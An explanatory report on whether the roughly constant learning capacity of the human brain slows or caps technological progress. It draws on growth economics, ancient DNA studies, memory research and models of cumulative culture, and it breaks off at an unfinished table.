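# Cultural accumulation and the constant human brain: does human learning limit the pace of technological change?

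## The argument that human learning sets the pace

Cumulative culture is the process by which people improve knowledge and techniques over many generations, until no one person could have invented the result alone. Steam engines, algebra and modern medicine came about this way. Biologists and anthropologists who study this process, and economists who study its effect on growth, have noticed that the stock of knowledge grows from one generation to the next. Yet each person starts with almost none of it and has one lifetime to catch up. If the inborn capacity to learn has barely changed while technology has grown (a claim this report calls biological constancy), then human learning might slow technological change, cap its speed or eventually stop it.

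Written out, the argument runs:

1. Knowledge accumulates. Each generation inherits most of what earlier generations knew and adds to it.
2. Every newborn has to learn it again. Parents can leave their children a library, but not an understanding of the books.
3. People learn at a limited rate and have a limited number of years to do it in. Neither has changed nearly as much as the stock of knowledge.
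4. So a growing share of each life goes to learning, and less remains for invention.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) explains that people can hand over a machine or a building but not their human capital, the skill and knowledge they carry, because the individual "is born with little knowledge and absorbs information at a limited rate". Newton said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that one has to climb onto them first, and that the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows.

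The physicist Christopher Baird gives a popular version of this argument in *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013). He says that in Newton's day a student could learn all the physics then known by spending a year with Newton, whereas a physicist now needs several years after the doctorate to get up to date in one narrow field. Baird concludes that the human brain limits technology. But he does not separate the time it takes to learn old physics from the possibility that the easy discoveries, which he compares to low-hanging apples, were made first. Only the learning time belongs to this argument, because if the easy discoveries are gone, the rest would be hard even for someone who could learn all of physics overnight. Baird also relies on the claim that a computer cannot do anything new, which was easier to defend in 2013 than it is today.

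The fourth step also requires that catching up takes longer when there is more to learn. The acquisition cost, meaning the time and effort a newcomer spends learning what earlier generations knew, need not rise in line with the stock of knowledge. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, explicitly adds the assumption that people learn ideas in roughly the order in which they arose historically. British pupils learn arithmetic, algebra and calculus in that order, but they do not learn the Babylonian base-60 number system before the decimal one, and Mesoudi grants that the assumption may fail in some fields. Where teachers find a shorter route, the share of life spent learning can stay level or even fall.

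### Ceiling, speed limit, drag

Even if all four steps are correct, it is not obvious how strong a conclusion follows. The strongest is a **ceiling**, where learning eventually halts progress. A weaker one is a **speed limit**, where progress can continue forever but no faster than some maximum rate. Weaker still is a **drag**, where progress is slower than it would be if people had less to learn.

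Mesoudi argues that cultural accumulation could reach a ceiling. People have limited time, so learning could eventually take up all of it, leaving none for innovation, and accumulation would stop. Whether a model produces this result depends on how it treats learning. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* points out that in several earlier models, the speed of social learning is assumed to rise in proportion to the knowledge a learner lacks, so someone with twice as much left to learn learns twice as fast. The ceiling appears once Mesoudi drops that assumption.

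The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that there is clearly a point at which "unenhanced humans" cannot think fast enough to keep up with technical progress. He still expects progress to keep accelerating, because he expects machines to do most of the thinking. He therefore disputes only the argument's assumption that human brains will go on working alone.

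Benjamin Jones argues that the need to learn slows technological change. In his model, innovators need more and more education and each contributes less, but a growing population keeps supplying new innovators and the economy keeps growing.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. A finding that inventors now start later in life would support a drag, but knowledge could still grow for ever. A record of fast growth is evidence against a nearby ceiling but not against a drag, since growth might have been even faster without the drag.

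### Growth sped up while the brain stayed the same

Over the long run, progress sped up as knowledge accumulated, whereas the argument taken by itself suggests it should have slowed. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that for almost all of that time technology progressed extremely slowly. Farming, metallurgy, writing and cities came only in the last 10,000 years. Even if modern brains date to 40,000 years ago, as some scholars hold, tens of thousands of years passed with very little technological progress.

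Nobody has a direct measure of technology that reaches back so far, so economists use population. The reasoning goes back to Malthus: where people live near subsistence, a better technique feeds more mouths and leaves the average person about as poor as before. That fits the pattern Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes (he is an economist too, and not the Jones of the burden of knowledge). For thousands of years living standards rose very little although technology and population both grew, and then consumption per person shot up in less than two centuries. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put together estimates going back a million years. Some of them:

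| Year | World population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

The early figures are rough, and the rise was not smooth, since world population fell in the century of the Black Death. But correcting any plausible error in the prehistoric figures would not raise such tiny growth rates to modern levels.

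One standard explanation for the acceleration of technological change is that a larger population has more people to come up with ideas. William Petty argued in 1682 that an ingenious man is more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. Modern versions add that ideas are nonrival: one person's use of a method doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so an invention takes the same effort whether it benefits a village or a continent. In Kremer's model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Technology in turn determines how many people can live, so the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, which makes population grow much faster than exponentially. In Kremer's 37 observations, annual population growth is about half a percentage point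 higher for each additional billion people, and near zero when population is near zero.

Three electrical engineers had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown, because in it families have fewer children once incomes rise far enough. He also accepts that research output depends on more than population size. Poor, populous countries such as India and China had low research output per person, and he suggests that inventiveness rises with income.

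Kurzweil gives the other standard explanation, that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the stages get shorter. Stone tools and fire took tens of thousands of years, but by AD 1000 a major change took only a century or two. His favourite example is computers. He says engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper, whereas designers now set some high-level parameters and machines work out a dozen levels of detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, states the claim as equations. Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, which gives exponential growth. If the resources that go into computation also grow exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The equations have no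 term for people or for anything they have to learn. The accompanying data cover calculating machines in the twentieth century, which is weak support for a claim about all technology since the stone axe.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because their causes rose together, as better tools fed more people, who in turn made better tools. A data series for the whole world covers only one such history, and almost any factor that grew at an accelerating pace throughout it will fit the data.

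### The idea production function

Economists have a formula that covers both explanations. It is the idea production function:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

*A* is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, and *L* is the number of people looking for them. The constant *c* sets how productive they are on average. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is below 1, they find less than twice as many because some of them look for the same ideas. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, which Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers. If φ is below zero, existing ideas make new ones harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a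 pond with a limited stock. The hypothesis that easy discoveries come first is called fishing out.

Kremer's simple model is the case λ = 1 and φ = 1, with the whole population as *L*. Kurzweil's first equation has φ = 1 and no *L*. When he adds growing resources, his formula has the same form as Kremer's, with resources in place of population.

Kremer recognizes that the population series fits two explanations. Growth could be proportional to population because people do the inventing, or because technology speeds up its own growth, with φ at about 4, and the number of people makes no difference (λ = 0). He uses modern data to rule out the second explanation. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have raised its growth rate eightfold, and no increase close to that occurred. He concludes that φ is at most 1. He admits that φ might have been about 4 until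 recently and then dropped, but finds this implausible because systematic science has made one discovery more likely to lead to another.

Kremer also has more direct evidence from regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BC, when rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. All five began with similar tools, so if tools alone drove progress, they should have advanced at a similar pace. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The Tasmanians had even lost the art of making bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of land area, and so probably of initial population. The probability of that match by chance is 1 in 120. But there are only five cases, and land differs in quality as well as size.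 When Kremer fits his model to the Old World, it predicts a population density for the Americas about a sixth of his own estimate. The comparison is evidence against the view that tools alone drove progress, but it doesn't show how much tools multiplied what people could do.

With φ below 1 the formula has a simple long-run solution. Divide both sides by *A* to get the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = c · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

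This fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting these equal gives a steady growth rate of ideas of **λn/(1−φ)**. If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1% a year, ideas grow at 1% divided by 0.5, or 2% a year. In seventy years, the number of researchers doubles and the stock of ideas quadruples.

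Suppose the population then stops growing. People keep having new ideas, but each year's ideas add proportionally less to the stock. Growth falls from 2% to 1% after a century and keeps falling towards zero.

The value 0.5 is only for illustration, and estimates of φ differ widely. Kremer combined his historical result with modern growth rates and got φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, which also produces growth of 2% a year. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gets φ of about −2 from American data if λ is 1. Much of the difference comes from how they measure *L*. Kremer used population growth, while Jones uses research effort, which grew far faster without any matching rise in productivity growth. With φ = −2, population growth of 1% sustains growth of only a third of a percent a year. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth. Most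 of the rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a larger share of people in research, and none of these trends can continue forever.

Jones thinks better-trained researchers could not take the place of more researchers. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone studies for twenty years, researchers' productivity rises by a fixed amount and then stops rising. For their quality to grow steadily, children would have to learn faster in proportion to what their parents knew, so that a child whose parents had twice the human capital would learn twice as much per hour. He finds essentially no evidence for this.

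Learning enters the formula mainly through φ, but φ also reflects other factors. A low φ may mean that the easy ideas have already been found ("fishing out"), that newcomers need longer to reach the knowledge frontier (the most advanced knowledge in their field), or both. Benjamin Jones notes that in his model the burden of knowledge, his name for the rising cost of learning that successive cohorts of innovators face, affects growth much as fishing out does. So a low estimate of φ does not by itself show that learning is the cause.

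In these terms, a drag is a lower φ. A speed limit is the steady growth rate λn/(1−φ), which does not depend on the constant *c*. If everyone suddenly learned twice as fast and invented more as a result, growth would jump and then sink back to the old rate, unless the change also altered φ. The growth rate of the number of researchers caps long-run growth, although a fixed learning capacity may be one reason why φ is low. A ceiling cannot occur, because as long as anyone is searching, dA/dt stays above zero and the stock of ideas grows without bound, however negative φ is. A ceiling requires a different formula, in which the flow of new ideas falls to zero at some finite level of knowledge.

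## What stays constant in the human learner

The evidence for biological constancy, the premise that inborn learning ability has barely changed, comes from skulls and DNA, because psychologists cannot test the memory of people who died 10,000 years ago. In living people, they have measured how much a person can hold in mind, store and act on.

### Brain size

The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, their braincase volumes, which researchers use to estimate brain size, already fall within today's range. But the braincases are elongated, whereas those of living people are round. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* dates the arrival of the modern shape to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and according to *From fossils to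 mind* only fossils younger than 35,000 years match the brain shapes of living people. Nobody knows whether people with rounder brains learned any better. If they did, the learner's biology has been constant for about 35,000 years instead of 300,000, which still covers farming, writing and all of science.

Human brains may have shrunk since the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from that period and find a reduction since. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the fall over the last 10,000 years at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres. ScienceAlert reports a similar figure, 10.7%, from Jeff Stibel's analysis of 298 estimates of brain mass.

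Other researchers doubt that the fall in brain size happened. The anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues had dated it to roughly 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare says in a University of Nevada, Las Vegas announcement that his team re-examined the same data and found no change in 30,000 years, and probably none in 300,000. The two groups still disagree. A mathematical model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a fall of only about 20 grams, some 180,000 years ago.

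On either view, brains did not grow as technology advanced, but brain size is a poor guide to ability. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out, yet the cow is no smarter. Inherited learning ability could therefore have changed without any visible change in the skull.

Physical limits make it doubtful that evolution could quickly produce a much faster brain. The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but burns 20% of the calories a person uses at rest. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Thinner fibres save space, but below a certain width the accidental opening of one molecular channel can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculated this limit to be 150 to 200 nanometres, and told Scientific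 American that fibres in the human cortex are already close to it.

### What ancient DNA adds

DNA from old bones gives a more direct test. Geneticists look for genetic variants that go with a trait in living people, such as height or a high score on an intelligence test. They add up the effects of the variants a person carries into a polygenic score, which loosely predicts the trait. They can calculate the same score for people who died thousands of years ago and see whether the average rose or fell over time.

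In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from the remains of 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years. They found that natural selection had raised the average polygenic score for intelligence tests by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and on an IQ test it is 15 points.

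This change is small for the time it took, though it seems to contradict the idea that human biology has stayed constant. If test performance changed one for one with the polygenic score, a change of 0.74 standard deviations would be about 11 IQ points in 10,000 years, or a thirtieth of a point per generation. This conversion is rough because the score captures only part of the inherited differences between people, so the true change could be smaller or larger.

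The timing of the rise matters more for the pace of technology. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and after that the trend approaches zero. Printing, calculus and the steam engine all came later. In Iceland, selection over the last century lowered the genetic score for schooling.

Akbari and colleagues do not know what trait selection favoured. For most of the period there were no schools, incomes or intelligence tests. Many of the variants associated with higher test scores today are also associated with less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how bodies handle food. The team split the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts and found that both had risen by similar amounts. They found no sign of selection on brain volume.

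The main technical dispute is about migration. Farmers or herders who moved into a region brought their own mix of variants, so the average score could change without any selection. Mistaking the effects of migration for selection can produce large errors. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelmingly significant trend in the score for height, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which analysed more than 1,600 ancient genomes, likewise attributes the height gap between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of ancestry from steppe herders, not to selection.

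To check whether migration had produced the schooling result, Akbari's team repeated the test with variants that other researchers had identified in East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to Europe's. The result held up clearly with those variants, and more weakly with variants identified by comparing members of the same family. In the family-based test, chance alone would produce a result as strong about two or three times in a hundred.

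Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, analysed DNA from 7,244 people from five regions of the world. They found 31 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection, where Akbari's team had found 479. To avoid mistaking ancestry for selection, they mainly tested each trait outside the part of the world where geneticists had identified its variants. They report changes in skin colour, immunity and a few other bodily traits, but in no cognitive trait. Their method often misses weak selection, so these results don't refute Akbari's larger study. Even in Europe, where they have the most data, the method detects only about half of the variants that give carriers a 2% advantage, and the typical advantage in Akbari's list is below 1%.

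Some inherited abilities that matter for learning seem to have stayed level. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* compared 3,244 ancient people, also from West Eurasia. Their genetic score for general cognition rose over time, but the part from DNA regions linked to language stayed flat. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on the variants linked to dyslexia over 15,000 years, although people invented writing during that time.

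In *Touching and pushing the limits of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains how people can read without having evolved to. Children who learn to read reuse a brain network that evolved to recognise objects and faces. Over the centuries, people also changed the shapes of letters so that this network could learn them easily, while the brain itself stayed much the same.

### Test scores that rose too fast for genes

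IQ test scores rose during the twentieth century, much faster than any of these genetic changes. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who in 1987 compared results from fourteen countries and found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Some of his best data came from the Dutch army, which gave the same test to nearly all young men. Their average rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

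Selection cannot explain the Dutch rise of 20 points in one generation. If half of the variation in scores is inherited, children keep, on average, half of their parents' advantage over the rest of the population. The parents would therefore have needed an average advantage of 40 points, which would happen if only the top 1% of scorers had children. Even if 80% of the variation were inherited, only the top eighth could have had children. Nothing like that happened in the Netherlands. The rise was also about 600 times as fast as the 11 points in 10,000 years that the ancient DNA suggests.

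Evidence from families supports the same conclusion. Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose for decades and then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) compared brothers and found both the rise and the fall within families. Brothers inherit their genes from the same parents, so a change in which families had more children cannot be the cause.

IQ scores rose most on abstract puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, and much less on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Flynn argued that this was because people had become used to sorting the world into abstract categories. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Someone today would say that both are mammals, and the test counts only this answer as correct.

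The Flynn effect shows that people with the same genes can perform very differently if they grow up in a different environment. It does not show that they learn everything faster, since arithmetic and vocabulary scores should then have risen along with puzzle scores.

### Measured limits

**Working memory** is what a person can keep in mind at one moment. In a typical experiment, people see several coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then see them again and say whether one has changed colour. Most people do well with three or four squares and worse with more. Older estimates of about seven items came from tests that let people repeat the items to themselves or group them. The psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that prevented both and concluded that adults hold about four items, usually between three and five.

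But an item can be large. Someone who recognises 1, 9, 4 and 5 as the year the Second World War ended can hold the four digits as one item. So a person who has learned a subject can think about more of it at once, even though the number of items stays the same. Dehaene says that learning to read doubles verbal working memory. This may not conflict with Cowan's figure, since literate people may be better at grouping and repeating items, which Cowan's experiments prevented.

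**Lifetime memory** is much harder to measure. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, and later took a memory test. He estimated how much they had learned in bits, often by comparing their answers with those of people who had never seen the material. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. People retained roughly one or two bits for each second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

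**Behaviour** is also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits a second. For each task, they count the actions a person could have taken, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

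Slow fingers do not explain the limit. In one kind of Rubik's cube contest, players study the cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who has memorised one has taken in 65 bits. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, without having to make any of the moves yet. Other tasks give figures between about 5 and 50:

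| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of zeros and ones (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The differences are small compared with what the senses take in. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times as much as the person acts on. Zheng and Meister don't know why the gap is so wide. Part of the answer is that the eye handles the whole scene at once, while people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

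The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious control people need to stand and walk. That is a fair criticism of the estimate as a measure of everything the brain does, but it matters less for learning a science, which people do mostly with their attention on it. Zheng and Meister also consider whether people could absorb far more without noticing. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but this required only about two bits of information.

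### What 10 bits a second leaves out

At 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person processes about 210 million bits a year, or about 6.3 billion bits (800 megabytes) in 30 years. As English text at one bit a letter, that would fill about 12,600 books of 100,000 words. Landauer's billion bits would fill about 2,000. A large national library has millions of books, so no one could learn more than a tiny part of what is in it.

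The brain probably has enough room for whatever a person can take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would collect less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. They acknowledge that the true capacity must be far lower, but the comparison suggests that time, rather than storage, limits learning.

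But these figures measure actions, not understanding. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits a second covers only the distinctions that change the result of a task. For a typist, that means which key she presses, not how hard she presses it. A typist who copies out a mathematical proof gets the same score whether or not she understands it. The mathematician who spent a year finding the proof would score far lower, because he wrote so little in that time.

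Bits also measure how hard something is to predict, not how much a person can do with it. Memorising the first thousand digits of pi takes about 3,300 bits. Someone who understands a one-line formula for pi has learned fewer bits but can work out those digits and as many more as they like. So a fixed rate of learning does not limit how much people can do with what they learn, provided that someone finds shorter ways to express it.

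### What varies when genes do not

Even if inborn capacity has stayed the same, people differ in how much of it they get to use, partly because of schooling. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. People also spend more years in school than they used to, and economists attribute part of economic growth to this increase.

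Health affects learning before school begins. A lack of iodine during pregnancy can cause lasting damage to the child's brain. In 1924 American manufacturers began selling iodized salt, and James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimate that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had lacked iodine most. This gain involved no genetic change, and it cannot be repeated, because extra iodine does not help children who already get enough.

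People also live longer. World life expectancy at birth was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is now above 70. Much of this gain comes from fewer deaths in childhood, so an adult's expected working life has grown by much less. Still, early death now wastes far less of the effort a society puts into educating children.

What schools teach has also changed, and better teaching can make old discoveries quicker to learn. Dehaene notes that Newton's greatest achievements are now within reach of any student of physics and algebra. Newton had to invent the mathematics he needed, but a student today learns it from a textbook in a few months, with a brain no better than those of Newton's contemporaries, few of whom could follow his work.

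## How knowledge accumulates across generations, and a model in which it stops

For most of human history nobody could write, so knowledge passed from one generation to the next only if people copied each other. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) compares this process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only forward. Someone improves a technique, others copy the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there.

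The ratchet needs faithful copying as well as occasional improvement. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, argue that copying probably matters more, because the more a group knows, the more its members must reinvent when copying fails. Some learners in their model see only the results of other people's work. Suppose everyone makes spears of the best length, 200 centimetres, but a beginner would guess 150. If beginners look at finished spears but give their own guess a weight of one fifth, they will make spears of 190 centimetres. The next generation will make them 182 centimetres long, and the one after that 176. Learners who instead copy the maker's idea of the right length will keep making spears of 200 centimetres.

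Copying does not always have to be so exact. Derex describes experiments in which people improved simple tools only by trying to reproduce the finished object, because they could tell from its design how to make it. A technique can also improve over generations without anyone knowing why it works, if learners copy whoever gets the best results. Researchers still disagree about how much it helps to understand why a technique works.

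### Henrich's formula

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) used a model to work out how many people the ratchet needs. Each of *N* people has some level of skill at, for example, making baskets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short of that person, typically by α (alpha). But their results vary by an amount that depends on β (beta), and occasionally a learner does better through luck or experiment. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results.

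The average skill of the next generation follows in three steps:

1. The most common result among learners is the best person's skill minus α. The long tail pulls the average up a little, by 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant.
2. In a group of *N* people, the best person is on average β ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. So the next generation's average equals the present average, plus β ln *N*, minus α, plus 0.577β.

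This gives the formula:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

With α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and a group of 100, the best person is 0.230 above the average, and learners fall short of that person by 0.171 on average, so the group gains 0.059 each generation. In a group of 20, the best person is 0.150 above the average, so the group loses 0.021 each generation. Gains and losses balance at about 31 people. Below that number, the group gradually loses its skill even though everyone copies the best person available.

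With these values, only about one learner in 55 outdoes the person they copy. The chance of at least one such learner is 84% in a group of 100 and 31% in a group of 20.

A group must be larger to keep a harder skill. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the group needs about 230 members, and at 0.4 it needs about 1,700. One population can therefore improve its simple techniques while it loses its complicated ones, as the textbook chapter *Demography* points out.

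The strength of this effect depends on Henrich's assumptions. According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Bentley and O'Brien suspect that the strength comes from the Gumbel distribution and from the rule that everyone copies the most skilled. On a Gumbel curve, the best of 100 people is 3.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 10,000 is 7.2 above it. On an ordinary bell curve, the figures are about 2.5 and 3.9, so extra people help much less. If learners copied people at random, population size would drop out of the formula, and with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05 skill would fall in every generation.

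### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared. Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over the roughly 8,000 years after the sea cut the island off, probably including how to make bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. A Discover magazine article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) puts the island's eighteenth-century population at about 4,000.

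According to the formula, 4,000 people would lose a skill only if α were about nine times β, compared with four times β in the example above. The model can therefore reproduce the Tasmanian losses if the lost techniques were hard enough to copy. But archaeologists cannot measure α for a technique that nobody practises any more, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the model.

Some archaeologists doubt that the losses need this explanation. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the link between population and past changes in technology. Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), concludes that the Tasmanian record contradicts the population models' predictions. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*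 mentions a review that found the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made other, more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, the island's technology changed without becoming simpler overall.

The islands of the Pacific offer a better test, because there are more of them. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten island peoples at the time of first contact with Europeans. They counted the tools and the working parts of each. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as sixteen. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

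Ten peoples are a small sample, and studies elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding peoples and also found larger and more complex toolkits in larger populations. Several surveys of hunter-gatherers found that the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by Collard and others which found that more than two thirds of tests of the population hypothesis do not support it.

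Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), think that many of these tests are unfair. Henrich's model depends on the number of people who learn from one another. A band of 50 hunters who regularly meet their neighbours may belong to a much larger learning group, which a census of the band would not count. Some of the negative studies also reuse the same data, so they are not independent. Finally, the model describes one person's skill, while archaeologists usually count the tools of a whole society.

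The definition of complexity matters too. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) replaced the earlier models' definition with one from the social scientist Herbert Simon and found that population had a much smaller effect. The evidence that population affects technology is reasonable for farmers and islanders and weak for hunter-gatherers, and none of it shows how fast a modern society can advance.

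### The collective brain

Anthropologists use the term "collective brain" for the idea that a connected population can solve problems no member could solve alone. Derex gives the smartphone as an example. A population can also preserve more knowledge than any one member has, as long as someone learns each part of it.

Derex and Mesoudi describe simulations in which more migration between groups helps knowledge accumulate, much as a larger population does. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that accumulate techniques separately and then exchange members, who combine those techniques into new ones. In this model, a small increase in population can have a disproportionately large effect on the number of techniques. But too much contact can slow progress, because if everyone constantly copies everyone else, the groups become alike and have less to combine.

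With a collective brain, no one needs to know everything, but someone must still learn each part from the beginning. Henrich's formula leaves out this effort, since α is the same for the thousandth improvement as for the first.

### When copying gets harder

Mesoudi changed this one assumption. In his version the learners' shortfall grows in proportion to the skill that the previous generation had already reached. If *z* is that generation's average skill, the formula becomes:

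change in average skill = −α*z* + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

At first *z* is close to zero, so learners lose little and the group improves quickly. As *z* rises, the loss grows while the gain stays the same. Progress stops when they are equal, at:

highest average skill = β(0.577 + ln *N*) / α

With α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and 100 people, skill levels off at 1.30, in arbitrary units. The gap to that ceiling shrinks by a fifth in each generation, so a group that starts at zero gets halfway there in about three generations and nearly 90% of the way in ten. Under Henrich's original formula, the same group's skill passes 1.30 after about 22 generations and keeps rising.

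This ceiling rises only slowly as the number of people grows. With 1,000 people it is 1.87. Doubling the original ceiling takes about 17,800 people, and tripling it takes about 3.2 million.

But the ceiling stays fixed only if the population does. If the population grows by 1% a year, ln *N* rises by 0.25 every 25 years, which raises the ceiling by about 0.06. Skill then keeps rising at that pace for as long as the population grows, so the model limits the rate at which skill rises instead of setting a maximum level. Similarly, long-run growth in the idea production function depends on growth in the number of people.

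In Mesoudi's formula, skill rises fastest at the start and then slows, whereas scientific output grew faster and faster. For example, the number of published abstracts in mathematics grew by about 2.5% a year between 1868 and 1965. Partly because of this mismatch, Mesoudi built a more detailed model.

### A lifetime's budget

In the detailed model, knowledge is a series of steps that everyone must learn in order. Each step has 100 possible solutions. Roughly half are useless, many of the rest help a little, and a few are very good.

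Each person has 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. A newcomer first copies what the previous generation knew, at 5 units a step. Any remaining effort goes to inventing, at 10 units an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The first generation has no one to copy, so each person can make 100 attempts and, if half fail, gains about 50 steps. People in the second generation use 250 units to copy those steps, which leaves 750 units for 75 attempts and about 37 more steps. In the third generation, people have 565 units left after copying and add about 28 steps.

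Each generation has more to copy and less effort left for inventing. Copying 198 steps takes a person 990 units of effort, which leaves enough for one attempt at step 199. If it succeeds, the next generation needs 995 units to copy all 199 steps. An attempt at a new step takes 10 units and only five remain, so everyone learns all the existing steps but nobody can try to invent another.

In general, the highest step is (budget − cost of inventing) / cost of copying + 1. The parts of this formula have very different effects:

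| Change to the model | Highest step |
|---|---|
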